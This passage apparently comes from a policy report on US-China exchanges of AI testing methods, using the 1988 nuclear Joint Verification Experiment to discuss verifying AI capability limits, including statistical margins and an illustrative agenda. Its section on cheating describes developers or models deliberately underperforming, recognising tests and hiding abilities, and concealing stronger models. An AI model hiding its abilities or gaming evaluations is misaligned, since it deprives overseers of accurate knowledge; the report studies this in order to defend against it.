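Finally, the mandate should set a date, about 90 days after the meeting, for deciding whether to continue. Sheehan hoped the November round would lead to a "structured ongoing dialogue", and MacCarthy and Schonander also want regular meetings. An exchange that continues automatically is harder to cancel during a political quarrel, but it can run for years without producing anything. The two governments could reserve a date for a second session and hold it only if both teams have finished the work they agreed to do.

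### An illustrative two-day agenda

The following agenda is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. No government has proposed it.

Before the meeting, each team runs the shared model on the same 100 public hacking tasks and writes a report in its usual style. The teams then exchange reports, and each tries to reproduce the other's score from the report alone, writing down every setting it has to guess. The teams use these guesses as the basis for discussion at the meeting.

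| Time | Work | Brought | Withheld | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00 | Check terms | Mandate and glossary | General policy statements | Corrected glossary |
| Day 1, 10:00 | Chinese team questions the American report | The report, the rerun and the list of guesses | Private tools and results for other models | List of details missing from the American report |
| Day 1, 14:00 | American team questions the Chinese report | The same material for the Chinese report | The same | List of details missing from the Chinese report |
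| Day 2, 9:00 | Both teams mark ten test records | Reviewed records of the shared model on public tasks | Unedited logs and any new attack code | Marking rules, with disputes noted |
| Day 2, 11:00 | Draft a reporting form | Both lists of missing details | Settings for private tests | One-page form |
| Day 2, 14:00 | Write the joint record | Notes from both sides | Names of speakers | Agreements, disagreements and unanswered questions |
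| Day 2, 16:00 | Assign homework | A second set of public tasks | Plans for other tests | One rerun for each team and a decision date |

Suppose the American team reports that the model solved 48 of the 100 tasks. The Chinese team repeats the test by following the report, and the model solves 37. It solved 14 tasks only in the American test and three only in the Chinese test. That split is too uneven to attribute to chance, so the report probably omits something important.

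The teams use the Chinese list of guesses to decide what to check. The report did not give the number of attempts, the token limit or the rule for solutions found online, so the Chinese team had to guess them. On the first morning, the Americans explain that they allowed two attempts per task, while the Chinese team had assumed one. The teams add the number of attempts to the form. After the meeting, the Chinese team repeats the run with two attempts and gets 46.

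By the second afternoon the form might cover:

- the exact model file, the tasks, and any tasks left out because of faults;
- the prompt, tools, attempts, and limits on time and tokens;
- access to the internet, and whether the agent reached anything outside the test network;
- the rules for success, partial credit and cheating;
- the number of refusals and the margin of error.

Most of the work in this example happens in writing before anyone travels. The strongest reason to meet is the joint marking on the second morning. Deciding whether an agent has cheated often depends on several small facts in a long record, and each answer prompts another question. If the written exchange leaves no disputed cases, the organisers should cancel the meeting and publish the form.

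The follow-up work is a better measure of the session's success than the mood of the meeting. Each team uses the new form to report a test on the second set of tasks, and the other team reruns it. If the gaps between the two teams' results shrink, the form works. If they don't, the teams have either missed an important setting or failed to follow the form, and the records should show which.

### Signs of failure

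Judging by the Geneva talks, a session could go wrong in several ways. The heads of delegation should agree on a response to each before the meeting, so that neither has to improvise in public.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| General speeches | Accept them in writing and move to the first report. If nobody has discussed a test by lunch on the first day, end the session. |
| Demands for chips in return for answers | Refer the demand to the trade channel and note it in the record. If it becomes a condition for continuing, stop. |
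| Requests outside the agenda | Give the standard reply, "we will answer in writing", and let reviewers at home decide. If the same request returns after a refusal, take a break and speak to the head of the delegation. |
| One-way answers | Compare the lists of unanswered questions at lunch and at the end of the first day. If one side has answered most questions and the other very few, pause until they are closer. |

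A simple count of answered questions can mislead, because one side might answer ten trivial questions and refuse the two that matter. Each team should therefore mark its three most important questions in advance, and the heads of delegation should look at those first.

The Americans, too, could make the exchange one-way. In May 2026 Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach to AI and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If this led Chinese testers to expect a lecture, they would have little reason to describe their own mistakes. Starting with Chinese questions about an American report, as in the agenda above, would help show that Washington also expects to learn.

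To keep an early end to the session from becoming a scandal, the delegations could state in the joint record only that they completed part of the agenda and would consult their governments. Both sides would still have the reports and reruns from before the meeting.

### Should testing talks depend on trade?

Trade and AI are already closely connected. Bessent leads the trade negotiations and also leads on AI. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Bessent announced the AI incident proposal in September, at the same appearance where he and the US trade representative announced progress on a "Board of Trade" for lowering tariffs. In October, The Star reported that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit (*US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026).

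There is a case for linking the testing exchange to trade talks. Trade gives senior Chinese officials a reason to pay attention, and a successful deal could give testers political cover. A Chinese official could also fairly ask why Chinese laboratories should help Americans understand their tests while Washington restricts the chips those laboratories need.

A tester cannot offer chips, and an engineer who expected them in return would have a reason to withhold answers until the chips arrived. If Beijing sees no value in better tests without a concession, more chips would not make its testers more candid. Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for safety. McGuire wants tighter export controls but still thinks cooperation on AI safety is possible, and would keep the two separate.

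Recent events offer some evidence that the two governments can keep AI talks separate from disputes over chip controls. American negotiators left chip controls out of the September incident proposal. In November the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. AsiaOne reported that Bessent then told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the leaders' understanding on military decisions. This is one case, and Bessent had an interest in presenting it as a success.

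Making trade progress a formal condition for testing sessions would add another way for the exchange to fail. If each quarterly trade round had an 80% chance of going well, and a session could take place only after a good round, the chance of holding all four sessions in a year would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Even with a separate mandate, disputes over other issues could interrupt the exchange. In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

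The testers should also avoid trade deadlines. The Miami summit in mid-December may decide tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country, so a session announced that week would look like part of the trade deal. The written tests and reviews would take at least six weeks, and the Lunar New Year falls on 6 February 2027, so March is more realistic for a first meeting.

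## From shared methods to checking an agreement

Advocates of exchanging test methods argue that it would help the two governments verify a later agreement on AI. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of cooperation between rivals that helped arms control.

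The experiment did help, but the two governments already had a treaty with a numerical limit and were arguing about how to measure it. The United States and China have no agreement limiting the capabilities of AI models, so their testers would be preparing for a treaty that may never exist.

### The dispute over nuclear yields

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries observed the limit from 1976 without ratifying the treaty. Each estimated the power, or yield, of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they sent through the Earth:

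magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

American scientists had worked out A and B mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Using the Nevada formula at other sites could therefore greatly overestimate an explosion's size. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recounted in *The Politics of Verification* that the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion the United States set off in Alaska in 1965.

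In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. A year later its scientific panel agreed that the figures needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet bombs. During the 1980s Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found little basis for the charge. According to its 1988 report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests did when scientists estimated them the same way. Such results are normal if a country tests close to the limit, because about half the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will be above 150 kilotons.

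The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic methods. A factor of 2 means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

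### The 1988 experiment and the new protocol

The two countries tried on-site measurement at an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side could use its own equipment at both tests because the Soviets had a method similar to CORRTEX.

In Nevada, the two American cables measured yields of 155 and 163 kilotons, so the US test was over the limit by the method the United States preferred. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department insisted that the test had complied. It may well have, because a reading of 155 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is consistent with a yield between about 119 and 202 kilotons.

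The United States did not release the on-site result for the Soviet test, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to this. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the test's yield at 118 kilotons from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres, using a formula based on Nevada tests.

Ifft, one of the American negotiators of the 1974 treaty, writes in the memoir *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both governments were satisfied with the experiment. Their new protocol let each side take on-site measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and inspect the site for tests above 35. It also gave each side access to three seismic stations in the other's country. The treaty entered into force with this protocol on 11 December 1990. The Soviets monitored two American tests under the protocol before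 American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans monitored no Soviet tests because Moscow had already stopped testing.

### Does AI testing have an equivalent?

A nuclear explosion's yield, the energy it releases, is the same no matter who measures it. Scientists can also determine the yield independently by chemically analyzing the radioactive debris, and use the result to check their other methods.

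They needed such checks because even CORRTEX depended on analysts' choices. For an American explosion in granite, readings from a 4.5-millisecond period gave an average yield of 110 kilotons, while a slightly shorter period gave 60, close to the announced yield of 62. Analysts had to choose the period based on their experience with earlier tests of similar size in similar rock.

AI testers have nothing like the debris from a nuclear test. A model's score depends on its tools, prompts and number of attempts, and no other measurement reveals its true ability. The nearest substitute for a nuclear explosion of known yield is an open-weight model that both sides have tested. By comparing results, they can learn that one team's set-up produces scores, for example, ten points higher than the other's, but not which team is closer to the model's full ability.

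Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a physical quantity that inspectors could measure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used a limit on the computing used for training as a stand-in for a more direct rule against dangerous AI, because they thought the field did not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss one. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

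The 1988 experiment also had a narrow purpose, which was to find out whether a particular method could check a limit the governments had agreed on 14 years earlier. American and Chinese testers could hold an equally narrow trial of a scoring method, but even if it succeeded, their governments would still have to decide what to limit.

Van der Vink and Paine were sceptical even of the nuclear precedent. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX if scientists calibrated them for the Soviet site. CORRTEX also needed advance notice and access to the site, so it could not detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official as saying that some of his colleagues welcomed these limits because arguing about CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban.

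Opponents of an AI agreement could delay it the same way, by demanding ever more accurate tests. Governments can make this harder by deciding early how much error they will accept.

Private scientists had also gone first. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. It was the first time the Soviet Union had admitted American scientists for arms control verification, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a talk from autumn 1988. This further supports letting independent AI researchers start with public tests.

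### What an agreement based on tests would need

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to release any model that could complete more than 40% of a certain class of hacking tasks without human help. They would need an answer to each problem that the nuclear negotiators faced:

| Requirement | Nuclear treaty | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A defined capability | Yield in kilotons | Share of a described class of tasks completed |
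| An agreed test | Crushed cable or seismic waves | New tasks built to a joint design |
| Minimum elicitation | Standard layouts for the explosion | Minimum tools, attempts, tokens and fine-tuning |
| A threshold and margin | 150 kilotons, with rare slight breaches tolerated | 40%, with a written margin |
| Proof of what the testers measured | Visitors at the test site | Proof that the tested and released models match |
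| A way to settle disputes | A joint commission | A joint commission with technical staff |

In an exchange, testers could draft the test, the elicitation standard and the margin. The governments would have to choose the capability and the threshold themselves, because those decisions determine which models their companies may release.

The definition should not depend on a developer's intentions. In the 1970s nobody could reliably distinguish a weapons test from a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, such as one used to dig a canal. The negotiators avoided the problem by treating every explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test. Hacking ability is just as hard to classify, since defenders use it to find flaws in their own systems. An AI agreement could cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

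The elicitation standard should be a minimum that the testing side may exceed. Otherwise a developer could meet it exactly while knowing that a slightly better agent would take its model over the limit. Under the nuclear protocol, if a country planned a large test with a non-standard layout, the other side could demand a reference test with a standard one and compare the two. Similarly, the agreement could require a developer that wanted to use unusual tools to run them with a public model first.

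Evaluators could prove that they tested the right model by comparing a hash of its file with that of the released version, or by using secure hardware if the model is private. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Even a small update changes the hash, so the agreement would have to state which changes require a new test. Otherwise, a developer could add hacking skills in an update the day after passing.

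The nuclear negotiators dealt with accidental breaches in an unwritten understanding. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, a White House memorandum by Scowcroft from the 1970s, set out its terms. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not violate the treaty, but either side could ask for consultations about them. Scowcroft told the American ambassador not to commit to a specific size for a "slight" breach.

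This flexibility did not prevent the later accusations. Ifft recalled that newspaper columns carried leaks about Soviet cheating, which scientists could not refute because the measurements were consistent with yields both above and below 150 kilotons. An AI agreement should therefore state the size of the margin in writing.

### A compliant model over the limit

A model that completes 38% of such tasks in the long run complies with the 40% limit. If evaluators give it 200 new tasks, the standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. The model could by chance complete 83 tasks, or 41.5%, and appear to break the agreement.

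This would not be a freak result. The model would score above 40% about one time in four. The governments could reduce such false alarms by alleging a violation only above a higher score, but they would then miss more real violations:

| Allege a violation if the score is above | Compliant model (38%) wrongly accused | Violating model (45%) missed | Violating model (50%) missed |
|---|---|---|---|
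| 40% | 25% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 45% | 2% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | Less than 0.1% | 93% | 53% |

A five-point margin looks reasonable if the governments mostly fear models that are far over the limit. If a model at 45% would already be dangerous, they should set the limit lower and keep the margin. They could also use more tasks. With 800 tasks and the same margin, they would almost never allege a violation by the 38% model and would miss the 50% model about 0.3% of the time. They would still miss the 45% model about half the time, because 45% is exactly the score at which they start to allege violations.

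The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of models tested. If evaluators used no margin and tested ten models like the compliant one in a year, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. With the five-point margin and 200 tasks per model, it would be about 18%. The governments could also require a second test on new tasks before either makes a public accusation.

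More tasks do not help if one side's method is biased. Suppose the governments chose the 40% limit using a basic agent, but American evaluators use a better one that adds seven points to every score. The compliant model would average 45%. Without a margin, the evaluators would wrongly report a violation about 91% of the time with 200 tasks and more than 99% of the time with 800. The longer test would make them more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, measuring more Soviet explosions could have made the Air Force more confident in the Nevada formula's wrong estimates.

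Both sides could find this bias by running their agents on the same public model, then agree on one agent or correct for the difference. A testers' exchange could do this before any treaty exists. This is the best reason to think shared methods would help with verification.

Combining methods can also reduce random error. If three independent seismic methods are each accurate to within a factor of 2, their average is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Three hacking tests that use the same agent are not independent, because a fault in the agent would affect all three.

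### Tests beside chips, data centres and people

Evaluations answer only part of the question of whether a country is complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the work into four tasks:

- Check that a declared model came from the training its developer described.
- Check that the declared model has the required properties, for example by testing it.
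- Check that known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
- Check that nobody has hidden data centres or large collections of chips.

Testers do most of their work on the second task. A government planning to cheat would avoid the strongest checks, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest one. Suppose evaluators would catch 95% of the dangerous models they test, but inspectors would find only 30% of secret data centres. The government would build a secret data centre, and its chance of getting caught would be about 30%, even if evaluators improved their rate to 99%.

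Baker and colleagues described six ways to do these checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Scher and Thiergart also considered physical inspections. The methods differ greatly in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready with little preparation | A small, loyal group could keep a secret |
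| Interviews with staff | Ready with little preparation | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | In use for other treaties | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |
| Inspections to count chips | Possible now, if governments allow access | Smuggled chips and secret sites |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Need development | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
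| Sensors that measure power use and similar signs | Need development | Margins of error could hide smaller violations |
| Security features inside AI chips | Need major improvement | Governments might have to replace millions of chips |

The first three methods depend more on people than on new technology, so a near-term agreement would have to rely heavily on those methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines monitoring of chips and limits on research with whistleblowers and national intelligence. It raises the possibility of paying whistleblowers, but notes that governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray them. American and Chinese testers are not well suited to work on that problem, and trying to would confirm the fears of counterintelligence officers on both sides.

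Exchanges between evaluation bodies could contribute more to the technology for checking an agreement. Baker and colleagues listed collaborations between AI safety institutes among the ways to run pilot projects. For example, CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could try to confirm that a score came from a particular public model, without involving a private one. Scher and Thiergart wrote that even perfect security would not allow governments to verify many important properties of AI systems, because the science of testing for them is still immature.

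### Cheating, hidden models and outdated tests

A developer could make its model underperform on purpose, for example by training it to fail tasks that look like the official test or by supplying an agent that wastes most of its tokens. Unlike nuclear weapons, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, so a model might also hide an ability without its developer's help.

Evaluators can make it harder to hide a model's abilities by using their own agent and by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, which may restore a suppressed ability just as retraining can remove refusals. They can also look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves difficult tasks but fails easy ones. Interviewing engineers could help too, because any who deliberately weakened the model would know. None of these methods can prove that an ability is absent, so they only partly answer the most serious objection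 to a limit based on scores, which is that abilities can be hidden. CAISI would also need good methods for detecting underperformance, and it should keep those methods out of any exchange.

A government could instead submit an honest model for testing and keep a stronger one secret. Better evaluations would not reveal the stronger model, just as CORRTEX could not find a secret explosion. Governments would have to account for chips and data centres, but Baker and colleagues considered only development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A small team running one copy of a stolen or secretly retrained model could escape most of the checks they described.

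Developers can also use a shared test to learn how to pass it. In the nuclear case, random error discouraged cheating because a country could not know whether a 200-kiloton test would be measured as 150 or 250. But an AI developer can practise on the official tasks, or a close copy, and submit its model only when the model reliably scores below the limit.

The two sides should therefore share the design of the test and keep the tasks secret until each test is over. A developer might then worry that the questions were unfair or could be used to extract its secrets. A pass-or-fail result, which Baker and colleagues also suggested, would reveal little about the model. Showing the developer more questions would reassure it but make cheating easier.

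Fairness is easier to check if each government writes half the tasks. With 100 tasks in each half and a model that completes about 40% of them, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the halves. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had trained on its own government's tasks, or that one half was harder. The commission could look into both possibilities before anyone made an accusation.

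The last objection is that AI tests will be out of date before a treaty takes effect. The nuclear negotiators wrote their treaty in five weeks, but it took 16 years to enter into force, and the United States stopped nuclear testing less than two years after that. The meaning of a kiloton didn't change in that time, but a hacking test can become too easy within a year or so, and a treaty that named a particular test would soon be useless.

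A treaty could instead set out how the commission replaces the test. The commission would run the old and new versions on the same public models. If models that complete 40% of the old tasks complete about 25% of the new ones, the new limit would be 25%. This works only if the two versions rank models in much the same order, so the commission would need to check that on several models from both countries. American and Chinese testers could practise this now with two public hacking tests.

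Even if the test were updated, the forbidden ability would still become cheaper to build. Baker and colleagues expected that better chips and algorithms would eventually make any fixed limit on AI capabilities impossible to enforce. They suggested concentrating verification on the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones. For hacking, that could mean fixing the flaws that such models find.
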